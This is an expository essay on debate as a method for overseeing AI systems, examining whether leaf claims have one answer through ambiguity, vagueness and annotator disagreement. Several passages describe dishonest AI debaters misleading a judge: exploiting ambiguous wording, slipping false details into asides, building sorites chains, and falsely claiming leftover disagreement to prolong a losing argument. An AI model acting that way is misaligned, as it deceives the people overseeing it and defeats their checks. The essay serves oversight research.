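# Ambiguity and legitimate disagreement in the smallest claims of an AI debate

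## What a debate asks of its smallest claims

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes this as a training method in which developers reward the winner, so the systems learn to be honest if honest arguments beat dishonest ones. The judge never has to settle the original question directly. The debaters break it into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can decide, and the verdict on that claim decides the debate. This last claim is called a leaf claim because the argument branches like a tree.

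### Why people cannot check some answers directly

People can supervise some tasks by doing them, as when they label images and a system learns to imitate the labels. They can supervise others, such as a robot's backflip, because they can recognise good work even if they cannot do it. Supervision is harder when a person cannot tell good work from bad even after seeing it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and has to respect unwritten requirements, so even an expert would struggle to assess the whole project. For example, the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. If it did, a reader of the finished paper would see only one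 surprising statistic and a sensible-looking method.

One remedy is to have another AI system look for flaws, but the person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, and the rebuttal can also be flawed. Irving and colleagues therefore let the exchange continue until it reaches a statement the person can judge correctly. They bet that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

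### Checking one path instead of the whole argument

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, temperatures, the time of year and every other destination. The debaters skip nearly all of this and follow a single line of replies, one path through the tree of everything they might have said.

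A judge can check one path through a tree of claims instead of the whole tree because an opponent chose the path. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater has a tree of claims in mind and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the opponent wants to win, is free to attack anywhere, and still ends up at a leaf that holds, the judge has reason to trust the leaves that nobody visited. This inference depends on the opponent being able to find a flaw if there is one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how it fails when an argument contains an error that neither side can locate with any feasible amount of computation.

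Where the inference holds, the judge has much less to check. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion. To spare the judge from checking every number, she also says how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after 30 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then tests that one number for primality.

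Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, and two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater faced a liar who had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar, so a good part of the benefit came from making the liar commit to a false claim before the debate began.

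### A small tree, from top to leaf

Debates in ordinary language need more explicit rules. *Writeup* describes a set that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in late 2019, using people as debaters. In each round, both sides support their position with a few sub-claims, and each may object to parts of the other's argument. The other side either concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection then becomes the topic of a new round, a step called recursion. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its round limit, the judge decides the final round, and the winner of that round wins the whole debate.

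In their example, the question is how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater says nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

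To reach nine, the dishonest debater has to invent a prime, and puts it in the lower half of the range. The honest debater objects there, so the next round concerns only the numbers up to 10. After another split and another objection, they are debating only the numbers between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater, when asked, has defined "between" as above 5 and up to 10. The judge looks at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, finds one prime, and rules for the honest side. This ruling also defeats the claim about nine primes, although the judge has never looked at the numbers from 11 to 20.

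### The two conditions on a leaf claim

We can rely on that verdict to settle the whole tree only if the leaf claim has one answer and this particular judge can find it.

In the mathematical versions of debate, the smallest claims are guaranteed to have one right answer that the judge can find. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a debate about the output of a logic circuit, a network of simple AND and OR gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge looks up that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. The leaf claim is something like "1 AND 0 gives 0", which anybody can check against the rule table.

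Theorists extend this picture to people with a human oracle, a stand-in for the judge that receives a question and returns an answer. Li and colleagues write it as a function $\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$, which takes a question as a string of bits and returns a single yes or no. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, uses a looser model, $H: X \to \Delta Y$, in which a question from the set $X$ yields a probability distribution over the answers in $Y$, since people are not perfectly consistent. He then considers what a debate could tolerate if the oracle were wrong on at most a small fraction of questions. This allows for a judge who errs, but it does not obviously cover claims with no single right answer, because calling an answer wrong requires a right answer to compare it with.

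The two conditions can fail separately. Irving and colleagues mention a coin flip whose result nobody reveals to the judge. "The coin landed heads" has exactly one answer, but no argument will let the judge find it.

Debate can fix milder cases of this kind. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge questions about short science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had read the stories, which contained the answers, and could reveal short quotations. Judges started near chance and reached 84% accuracy after hearing two human debaters, against 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 played the experts, the researchers found no difference between debate and a single adviser.

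Without the dishonest debater's explanation of "between", the claim at the leaf of the prime tree, that there are two primes between 5 and 10, has two readings, meaning reasonable ways to understand it. The claim is true if 5 counts, because the primes are then 5 and 7, and false if it doesn't, because only 7 is left. A judge can check either reading in seconds, but more evidence about primes or a cleverer judge won't resolve the ambiguity, because the open question is what the words mean. The ambiguity also affects the tree above the leaf. If the upper stretch and the count of primes up to 5 both include 5, the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. Each step can look right as long as nobody fixes the meaning of "between". Barnes and colleagues found dishonest debaters exploiting this kind of ambiguity in arguments about physics.

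Most of the encouraging evidence for debate concerns whether the judge can find an answer. Michael and colleagues drew their questions from a set in which every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the correct option. This screened the top question for having one answer, but not the smaller claims the debaters made along the way. Barnes and colleagues also wanted questions with clearly one right answer for anyone who understood the problem. Several promising candidates failed because the team noticed, while constructing the dishonest case, that the question left something out and that a different answer was fairly reasonable. If experimenters miss such problems when choosing questions at leisure, debaters will presumably miss them more often when producing leaf claims during an argument. Buhl and colleagues, who sketch how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe,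 list good human input among their key assumptions and expect it to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

### Atomic claims

For years, researchers who check machine-written text have built on the natural hope that a small enough claim will have one answer. *FActScore*, a widely used measure, gives the share of a text's "atomic facts" that a reference source supports. The *FActScore* paper (2023) defines an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information, and assumes that whether the source supports it is "undebatable".

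Splitting is useful when a sentence is partly true and partly false. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." A single verdict would be awkward, since Babbage was a mathematician but not French. Splitting the sentence into four claims, that he was a mathematician, a philosopher, a food critic and French, allows a separate verdict on each.

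Language researchers trace the idea of an atomic claim to the logical atomism of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He held in 1918 that the simplest facts consist of an individual having a property or standing in a relation to another individual, and that all other facts are composed of these. Russell's facts were conditions in the world that make statements true or false. Language researchers now use "atomic" for the statements themselves, and an atomic claim is one meant to assert a single fact that nobody can usefully split further. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) splits "The juggler performs at a party" into five assertions: there is a juggler, there is a performance, the juggler is the one performing, there is a party, and the performance takes place at the party.

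Where to stop splitting a text into claims is a matter of taste. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed definition of an atomic fact, and that human and machine annotators differ substantially over how many facts a text contains and how fine they should be. When Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on the same machine-written biographies, the finest produced an average of 42.3 valid claims per biography and the coarsest 20.0. *MedSNIP* (2026) uses two rules within one medical dataset. It splits a list of three side effects in a consumer answer into three claims, but keeps a whole chain of causes in a clinical case as one. The instructions in *PACE* (2026) warn against equating "atomic" with the shortest possible piece of text.

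None of these choices guarantees one answer. The claim about primes between 5 and 10 is about as short as claims get, and it still allows more than one. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the more careful definitions. It requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, to be checkable, to make sense without its context, and to carry enough information to rule out ambiguity relative to the original. The last three requirements are sensible, but meeting them takes work beyond splitting sentences. Splitting a sentence further can even make them harder to meet, because it removes surrounding words that made the meaning clear.

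### When careful readers give different answers

The problem is easy to see in natural language inference (NLI), a task in which an annotator reads two sentences and says whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. Suppose the first is "A man juggles for a crowd in a garden strung with lights" and the second is "The juggler performs at a party." One annotator answers "true" because they take the crowd, garden and lights to mean a party. Another answers "neither" because the event could be a ticketed show. Both have read carefully, but they disagree about what counts as a party and how strongly one sentence must support another to make it true.

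When people give the same item different labels for valid reasons, researchers call it human label variation. An annotator who answers "false" after misreading "juggles" as "jogs" has made an annotation error. In a table of results, both appear as a label that differs from the others.

The difference matters when a larger verdict depends on the item. *CLATTER* (2025), which applies the three NLI answers to the atomic parts of a claim, counts the whole claim as unsupported if one part is labeled false or neither. A debate that ends on the juggler's party is at least as sensitive to a single label, since its outcome would depend on which of the two careful annotators was the judge.

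A leaf claim avoids this if it is determinate, meaning that, given the facts, it gets the same verdict on every reasonable reading. A debater can make the claim about primes determinate by writing "greater than 5 and at most 10". The claim about the party is harder to fix. A debater could stipulate that any gathering of ten or more invited guests is a party, and the judge could then count guests, but the judge might no longer be settling the claim that the argument higher up the tree relied on. Can debaters and judges make leaf claims determinate, and what might they lose by doing so?

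## Identifying why a claim has no single answer

Whoever wants to repair a leaf claim has to know what is wrong with it. Adding a date helps if two judges have different years in mind, but does nothing for judges who disagree about what counts as a party. Linguists and philosophers have worked out most of the pieces of a diagnosis, which for a leaf claim might go like this:

1. Find two people who have read the claim carefully and given opposite answers. Ask each to restate it in other words.
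2. If the restatements match, the wording is probably not the problem. One person has made a slip, or they weigh the evidence differently.
3. If the restatements differ, look for the smallest change that turns one into the other. It may be the sense of a word, the grouping of words, an unstated detail, the setting, a cut-off on a scale, or something the sentence suggests without stating.
4. Work out the verdict on each reasonable reading. If the verdicts agree, leave the claim alone.
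5. If the whole dispute seems to hang on one word, ban the word and see whether the two people can still say what they disagree about.

A debate usually has only one judge, so the debaters have to point out when a claim can be read a second way. A debater who is losing on one reading has an incentive to point out another, but also to invent one that nobody would seriously hold.

### Senses, structure and missing details

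Ambiguity is the easiest cause to recognise, because readers can list the separate meanings. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, the philosopher Kit Fine (1975) uses the sentence "John went to the bank" about a man who is after fish, not money. The sentence is true if "bank" means a river bank and false if it means a money bank. Sentence structure can also create ambiguity, even when no word has two meanings. Suppose a clinic vaccinated old men and young women. "The clinic vaccinated old men and women" is true if "old" describes only the men, and false if it describes both.

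A claim is underspecified only if its truth depends on a detail it leaves out. "Water boils at 90 °C" is underspecified because it is true at an altitude of about 3,000 metres and false at sea level. Two judges can understand every word the same way but assume different altitudes. By contrast, Machina (1976), in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness*, considers the belief that a man called Horatio planted petunias yesterday. The belief leaves out his tools and the time of day, but it isn't underspecified in these respects, because planting with any tool at any hour would make it true.

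A context-dependent sentence gets part of its meaning from its surroundings and loses that part when someone moves it. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines two people disagreeing about whether Michael Jordan is tall, when one means tall for an academic and the other means tall for a basketball player. Leaf claims are especially prone to this problem because recursion takes a sentence out of the debater's argument, and the judge may then read it with a different comparison in mind.

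It can be hard to tell which of these causes applies. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, discuss whether "Then he sobered" makes "He was drunk" true. The answer may be unclear because "sober" has separate senses for alcohol and for other drugs, or because it has one sense and the sentence leaves out the substance. They found the distinction so unclear that they stopped trying to draw it. A debater can usually do the same, because naming the substance makes the claim clear in either case.

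Vagueness is different because listing a word's senses or supplying missing details won't remove it. Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, contrasts "heavy", which has no sharp boundary, with "weighs over 20 kilograms", which does. Fine uses invented number words to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity and generality. If "nice" applies to every number above 15 and to none below 13, with no rule for 13, 14 or 15, the word is vague because its meaning doesn't settle those three cases. If instead "nice" has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", the word is ambiguous, and "15 is nice" is false on the first definition and true on the second. If "above 15" is its only definition, the word is very general, but there is no doubt about which numbers it applies to.

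A word that has no borderline cases today can also acquire them later. Philosophers call this open texture, and it causes problems for anyone who writes rules in advance.

### What a sentence suggests and what it makes likely

Suppose every student passed an exam and a debater claims that some of them passed. The claim is literally true, but most listeners would also take it to mean that some failed, which is false. Linguists call this unstated meaning an implicature. Jiang and de Marneffe mention the standard test for one, which is whether the speaker can cancel it. "Some students came. In fact, all came" is not a contradiction, so "not all" is not part of the literal meaning of "some".

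Annotators split in a similar way over inferences that are likely but uncertain, though for a different reason. In one of Jiang and de Marneffe's examples, somebody calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators, 63 said it follows that Sir James thinks the thing is absurd, 35 said the text leaves this open, and 2 said it is false. They may all have read the sentences the same way and thought that a nod usually means agreement, but differed over whether "usually" is enough to say that the claim follows.

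In another example, a rule prevents certain people from restricting the timing of a product's release once somebody has issued it, and annotators are asked whether those people can restrict the timing. They clearly can't after the issue date, but the rule leaves the matter open before then. Annotators have to decide which moment the question concerns, so the uncertainty is about the wording rather than the facts. A tally of labels doesn't distinguish this case from Sir James's nod. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest asking annotators for explanations, several labels, or a position on a sliding scale, but leave those experiments for later.

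A debate should treat missing evidence differently from ambiguity. Sir James presumably has an opinion, so "Sir James thinks it is absurd" can have a single answer even if the judge lacks the evidence to find it, and another quotation from the story might help. When a claim about the release could refer to more than one moment, another quotation helps only if it shows which one the debater meant.

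### Ten sources of disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe wanted to know how often such causes occur in real labels. They started from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from sources such as fiction, government websites and conversations. Other researchers had collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 pairs on which exactly three of five annotators agreed. Jiang and de Marneffe drew 450 of these pairs at random and added 60 on which no more than two of the five original annotators had agreed.

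One annotator labelled 400 pairs, revising the list of categories along the way. A second annotator then joined, and both labelled the remaining 110 to check that the list did not fit only the first batch. They needed no new category. Their agreement was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, so even two trained linguists sometimes identified different causes.

The ten categories fall into three classes: the meaning of the sentences, gaps in the annotators' guidelines, and the annotators' behaviour. The counts below are for pairs with 100 labels, and one pair can belong to several categories.

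| Class | Category | What divides annotators | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Probabilistic enrichment | An inference is likely but not certain | 165 |
| Sentence meaning | Lexical | A word has several senses or leaves something open | 124 |
| Sentence meaning | Implicature | The first sentence suggests something it does not state | 24 |
| Sentence meaning | Imperfection | A typo or fragment obscures the meaning | 22 |
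| Sentence meaning | Presupposition | The first sentence takes something for granted | 12 |
| Guidelines | Coreference | Two phrases may or may not refer to the same thing | 75 |
| Guidelines | Interrogative hypothesis | The second sentence is a question, so it is neither true nor false | 15 |
| Guidelines | Temporal reference | The answer depends on the time | 12 |
| Annotator behaviour | Accommodating minimally added content | Some people overlook a small addition | 51 |
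| Annotator behaviour | High overlap | Shared words make a sentence seem to follow when it doesn't | 8 |

These frequencies describe pairs that had already divided people, so they don't show how often ordinary claims would do so. The pairs also had no surrounding text. Jiang and de Marneffe think context would settle many of the doubts about reference, time and unstated details, and debaters could supply some of it. The two largest categories look harder to resolve. Context often makes the sense of a word clear, but a judge may still not know how many people count as "many", or how probable a conclusion must be before it follows.

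Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, also think that clearer instructions can usually fix the guideline problems. They treat small additions as real differences in interpretation, but regard high overlap as more likely a sign of error. Their own scheme sorts ambiguity into lexical, syntactic, semantic and pragmatic types, so it covers sentence structure, which the older list leaves out. They say there is no established method for telling disagreements that come from the text apart from those that come from guidelines or annotators. For now, people therefore have to diagnose disagreements by examining claims one at a time.

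Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook additions to a statement more readily when these are far from its main point. In one pair of sentences, the first reports that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty. The second repeats this and adds "said the report", although the first mentions no report. Of 100 annotators, 97 accepted the second sentence. Only 7 did so for another pair, where the second sentence added that windsurfing equipment was for hire "all year round". A dishonest debater could presumably use this tendency by putting a false detail in an aside and leaving the main statement true.

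### Whether a borderline claim has an answer

Naming a comparison group does not make "tall" precise. People who agree about everyone's height can still differ on whether the claim "A man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall for an American man" is true. Philosophers disagree about why, and what a judge can hope for depends on which of them is right.

According to epistemicism, the claim is either true or false. Williamson (1994), in *Vagueness*, argues that removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into a non-heap, but that we cannot know which grain it is. By the same reasoning, tallness begins at an exact height. This sounds odd, but the view's main attraction is that, as Williamson (1997) points out in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, logicians can keep the rule that every statement, vague or not, is true or false.

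In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson argues that if a word like "bald" has a boundary, we can't find it because the word's meaning depends on how people use it. If they had used it very slightly differently, its meaning would have been slightly stricter, and no speaker would have noticed. Someone who correctly calls a borderline man bald could easily have used the same words and been wrong, so Williamson does not count the correct judgment as knowledge.

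For a debate, this means that a borderline leaf claim has one answer, but the judge cannot find it. The hidden coin flip also had an answer the judge could not find, but anyone allowed to look at the coin would know it. A borderline height stays borderline even after everyone has measured the man, and more capable debaters would presumably be no better able to find the answer.

Critics doubt that ignorance explains vagueness. *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* argues that Williamson at best explains why we cannot locate the boundary, not why we are at a loss throughout the borderline region. It describes a borderline case as one where two people can give conflicting verdicts without either being at fault. This is very close to what language researchers call human label variation.

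On Fine's theory, supervaluationism, "tall" has no hidden boundary. There are many admissible ways to make the word completely precise, and a claim is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. Our man is tall if the cut-off is 5 feet 10 inches but not if it is 6 feet. If both cut-offs are admissible, the claim that he is tall is neither true nor false, so the judge cannot find the answer, though a careful judge might well discover that there isn't one.

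Splitting a true claim can produce parts that are neither true nor false. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. Neither "The blob is pink" nor "The blob is red" has a truth value, but "The blob is pink or red" is true, because the blob falls on one side of the line wherever we draw it. A debater who splits this claim into its two parts produces two leaves that no judge can settle.

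Refutation also becomes less decisive. Machina complains that supervaluationists have to restrict arguments that derive a contradiction from a claim and conclude that its opposite is true. On their view, the contradiction shows only that the claim isn't true, and it may not be false either. Machina takes this as a reason to reject supervaluationism, but anyone who accepts it should worry about a debate that Alice wins merely because Bob's claim has failed.

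Machina prefers degrees of truth. Suppose Horatio soaked the flower bed and threw the young petunias on top of the soil, where some might survive. Machina would say that he planted them to some degree and to some degree did not. These degrees don't measure uncertainty about what happened, and a claim isn't partly true just because it comes close. For example, "All crows are black" is simply false if a few crows aren't black, however many are.

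The linguist George Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, puts numbers on the idea. Relative to American men of the time, Lakoff gives "tall" a value of 0.3 at 5 feet 7 inches, 0.55 at 5 feet 9, 0.8 at 5 feet 11 and 1 at 6 feet 3. Simple rules then give values for longer sentences:

$$|\text{not } P| = 1 - |P|, \qquad |P \text{ and } Q| = \min(|P|, |Q|), \qquad |P \text{ or } Q| = \max(|P|, |Q|)$$

If "John is tall" has the value 0.7 and "Bill is rich" has 0.4, "John is tall and Bill is rich" gets the lower value, 0.4. On this scale, our borderline claim has an answer, 0.8. A judge might get close to it, but can't report it if the only choices are true and false. The number is also uncertain, because Lakoff offers the values as personal intuitions and expects the curve that maps height to degree of tallness to be fuzzy too.

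Fine's blob is a problem for these rules. If "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" each have the value 0.5, then "The blob is pink and red" also gets 0.5. Fine thinks that last sentence is plainly false, because nothing can be both. Smith (2017) remarks in *Undead argument* that defenders of degrees of truth have answered this kind of objection several times without settling it.

Vagueness can also damage a chain of claims in which each step looks fine. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that a man with no hairs is bald, that one extra hair never stops a bald man being bald, and so that a man with a million hairs is bald. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but has to pick a faulty step for the judge. If Williamson is right, exactly one step is false and nobody can know which. If Fine is right, every way of sharpening "bald" makes some step false, but the false step varies with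 the sharpening, so the opponent can't point to any single step as false. On Lakoff's rules, an if-then step is fully true only when its second half is at least as true as its first. Each extra hair may make "bald" slightly less true, so each step may fall short of full truth by too little for a judge to notice. A debate that descends to one leaf may therefore reward the wrong side, even though both debaters can see the argument is bad.

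### The same verdict on every reading

Someone running a debate does not have to decide which theory of vagueness is right. For Fine, a claim is true when it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise. For Williamson, as *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* explains, we can know a claim only if it is true under every interpretation that our words could easily have had. For Lakoff, tallness comes in degrees, and a man of 6 feet 3 inches is tall to the highest degree, 1. All three accept that there are clear cases, and a judge can rely on those.

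Fine extends the same idea to ambiguity and counts an ambiguous sentence as true if it is true on each of its meanings. If John paid in a cheque and then went fishing by the river, "John went to the bank" is true whichever kind of bank the speaker meant.

A leaf claim can therefore be determinate without being free of ambiguity or vagueness. If $R(c)$ is the set of reasonable readings of a claim $c$, and $v(r)$ is the verdict on reading $r$ given the facts, the working test is whether

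$$v(r) = v(r') \quad \text{for all } r, r' \in R(c).$$

"There are two primes between 5 and 10" has no single answer, because "between" may or may not include 5. "There are fewer than four primes between 5 and 10" is true on either reading, since neither gives more than two. "There is one prime between 6 and 10" is also true on either reading, because neither 6 nor 10 is prime. Whether a claim has a single answer depends on the facts as well as the wording, so defining every loose word in a debate would waste effort.

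The test is only as good as its list of readings. Agreement among people is not a safe substitute for that list, because a large majority can settle on one reading without noticing another. In another of Jiang and de Marneffe's pairs, annotators were told that technological advances come in waves, and 82 of 100 accepted that advances in electronics do too, although plenty of technology is not electronic.

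"Reasonable" also has borderline cases, so some claims will neither clearly pass nor clearly fail. Fine calls the general problem higher-order vagueness. For example, a man can be a borderline case of a borderline case of baldness.

A leaf can also pass the test without supporting the claim above it. "John went to the bank" may be true whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution, but "so John has cash" follows only from the financial meaning.

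### Banning the disputed word

Some disputes look factual even though the two sides agree about all the relevant facts. Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and as a man walks around the tree, the squirrel moves too, so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its side, then behind it. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means.

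People often can't define their words well enough to notice this, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms. They then look for a sentence without those words that they still disagree about, and that would settle the original dispute if they agreed on it. If they find one, at least part of the dispute was about something other than the word, and they now have a clearer question. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether a suspect is a murderer can drop "murderer" and still disagree about who used the knife, but people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about once they drop "planet".

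"Are viruses alive?" is a good candidate, since Chalmers lists "What is life?" among the questions that tend to produce verbal disputes. Suppose Alice says that viruses are alive and Bob says they are not. The judge bans "alive", "living", "life" and "organism", and tries some plainer claims on them:

- Viruses carry genes.
- Populations of viruses evolve by natural selection.
- A virus cannot copy itself without a host cell.
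- A virus particle outside a cell has no metabolism of its own.

Alice and Bob accept all four claims. If they can't find another claim about viruses that they disagree on, they were disagreeing about the word "alive". Chalmers would then replace it with two new words. "Alive₁" could mean "carries genes and evolves by natural selection", and "alive₂" could mean "has a metabolism of its own". Viruses are alive₁ but not alive₂, and neither Alice nor Bob has any reason to deny this.

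If Bob had denied that viruses evolve, the dispute over the same sentence could have been factual, and biology could have settled it. Chalmers insists that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it, not on the sentence alone.

Once a judge knows that a dispute is verbal, it helps to check what role the disputed word plays in the argument. Perhaps Alice was arguing that penicillin will cure somebody's flu because it kills living things. Penicillin works by interfering with the cell walls of bacteria, and the flu virus has no cell wall. The useful leaf claim is about cell walls, and the judge can decide it without deciding whether viruses are alive. But sometimes the argument depends on the word itself, and Chalmers gives laws and contracts as examples. If a regulation covers "living organisms", somebody has to work out what the phrase means in that regulation.

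Evaluative words are harder to remove. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a lottery is a fair way to hand out school places. Without the word "fair", they may agree that every child has an equal chance and that the lottery ignores which children need a place most, but still disagree about whether need ought to matter. That disagreement is real, and defining "fair" will not end it. Banning "ought" as well would not help the judge make progress. Chalmers warns that people can run out of words for a disagreement that remains, and gives moral language as an example. If debaters can't restate a moral dispute after a word is banned, that is therefore only weak evidence that the dispute was merely verbal.

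Chalmers designed the method for people who want to understand each other. A debater trained to win might claim that a disagreement remains when none does, to prolong an argument it is losing. The judge would have to check whether the supposed remaining disagreement bears on the original claim, which takes some of the skill that debate was meant to make unnecessary.

### Causes, signs and remedies

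| Cause | Sign | Can rewording remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word: "John went to the bank" | Readers can list the separate senses | Yes, by naming the sense |
| Ambiguous structure: "old men and women" | Different groupings of the words give different claims | Yes, by reordering or splitting the sentence |
| Underspecification: "Water boils at 90 °C" | Adding one detail settles the answer | Yes, if the debaters know which detail the argument needs |
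| Context dependence: "Michael Jordan is tall" | The verdict changes when the sentence moves to another conversation | Yes, by writing the context into the claim, though vagueness may remain |
| Vagueness: "The box is heavy" | Small steps lead from a clear yes to a clear no, with no obvious place to stop | Often, with a measured cut-off, but this may change the claim |
| Implied meaning: "Some students passed" | A speaker can cancel the extra meaning without contradiction | Yes, by stating the extra meaning or ruling it out |
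| Likely inference: "He nodded, so he agrees" | People restate the claim alike but want different amounts of evidence | Partly, by stating how probable the conclusion must be |
| Contested classification: "Viruses are alive" | Nothing remains to argue about once the word is gone | Yes, by replacing the word, unless a rule or contract depends on it |
| Evaluative concept: "The lottery is fair" | People still disagree about what ought to matter once the word is gone | Only the verbal part |

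## Testing whether a disagreement is a mistake or a difference of interpretation

The diagnosis of a troublesome leaf claim assumes that two people have read it carefully and still give opposite answers, but whoever runs a debate usually knows only that their labels differ. If one of them misread the claim, the claim may be fine and that person can read it again. If both read it well, a second reading will probably produce the same split, and the debaters have to change the claim or accept that it has no single answer.

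In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences of interpretation, and preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Plank also noted that researchers had largely overlooked how to tell variation from error. Researchers have since developed a procedure for this. They collect several labels for each item, ask for a reason with each label, have the annotators judge everyone's reasons anonymously some weeks later, and estimate how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from the people. Most of this work uses natural language inference, so each item is a pair of sentences and each label is "true", "false" or "neither".

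### Collecting more labels

If annotators disagree only because of random slips, more labels should settle the answer. When an item has one right answer and each of five annotators independently gets it wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if half of all careful readers understand the item one way and half the other, the majority among five annotators will be down to chance. A hundred annotators will split close to 50–50, and adding a thousand more would only measure that split more precisely.

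Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested which of these accounts fits real labels. They took 100 items from each of five collections and had 50 people rate each item on a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After they dropped unreliable raters and items with too few usable ratings, 496 items remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

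For each item, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which is what random errors around one true value would produce. The second could use several bell curves, one for each camp of raters. They then checked which model better predicted the ten remaining ratings, so that chance clusters in the data would not be mistaken for camps.

For most items, a single curve did just as well as the second description. For 20% of items, the second description gave a second camp of raters more than a fifth of the weight, and allowing extra camps generally improved predictions of the unseen ratings. On one item, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

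Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 labels per item and kept the three plain answers for most of them. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 464,500 labels and includes the 1,599 items that Jiang and de Marneffe later sampled for their list of causes. Agreement is a poor measure of quality when careful people may differ, so they vetted annotators on easy items that nearly everyone answers alike. Newcomers had to get five of these right and then pass a short training round. About a tenth of the items they labeled after that were more easy ones, hidden among the rest, and anyone who scored below 75% on these had to stop.

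More labels did correct some items. Three of the five original annotators had accepted that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that the text leaves this open. The majority answer changed for 25% of the re-labelled items from one collection and 32% from another. These changes are not very surprising, because Nie and colleagues had picked items that first split three to two. The changed items make up only 4% and 5% of the full collections. On other items, the 100 new labels confirmed the split. When a text described a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, 50 annotators said it follows that the person is falling to safety, and 50 said it doesn't.

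Seven people still said the woman was listening to music, and we can't tell why from the count alone. They may have made a mistake, since even the vetted annotators got only about 92% of the easy items right. Or they may have thought that people wearing headphones are usually listening to music.

### Asking for a reason with each label

The obvious way to find out why annotators chose different labels is to ask them. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had 48 native speakers of English label 122 items and explain every label they chose, collecting at least ten explanations per item. In many earlier collections, people explained labels that someone else had supplied, so their explanations show how one could defend a label but not why anyone chose it.

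The reasons revealed few mistakes. In six responses, across three items, the annotator had evidently misread a sentence. Jiang and colleagues had also tried the usual filter, dropping people who fail control items with known answers, but it did not work on these data.

The study also included twelve items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The new annotators disagreed on these too, and gave legitimate reasons for labels that differed from the original one. Five matching labels are therefore weak evidence that a claim is determinate.

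Annotators can also choose the same label while reading an item differently, which happened in about 13% of the collection. In one item, a speaker says they are sick of winter because everything looks dead, and annotators were asked whether it follows that the speaker is "so sick of summer". Two answered "false", one because the speaker had named winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. If this were a leaf claim in a debate, both annotators would give the same verdict, but only one annotator's reading would support an argument higher up that needs the speaker to love summer.

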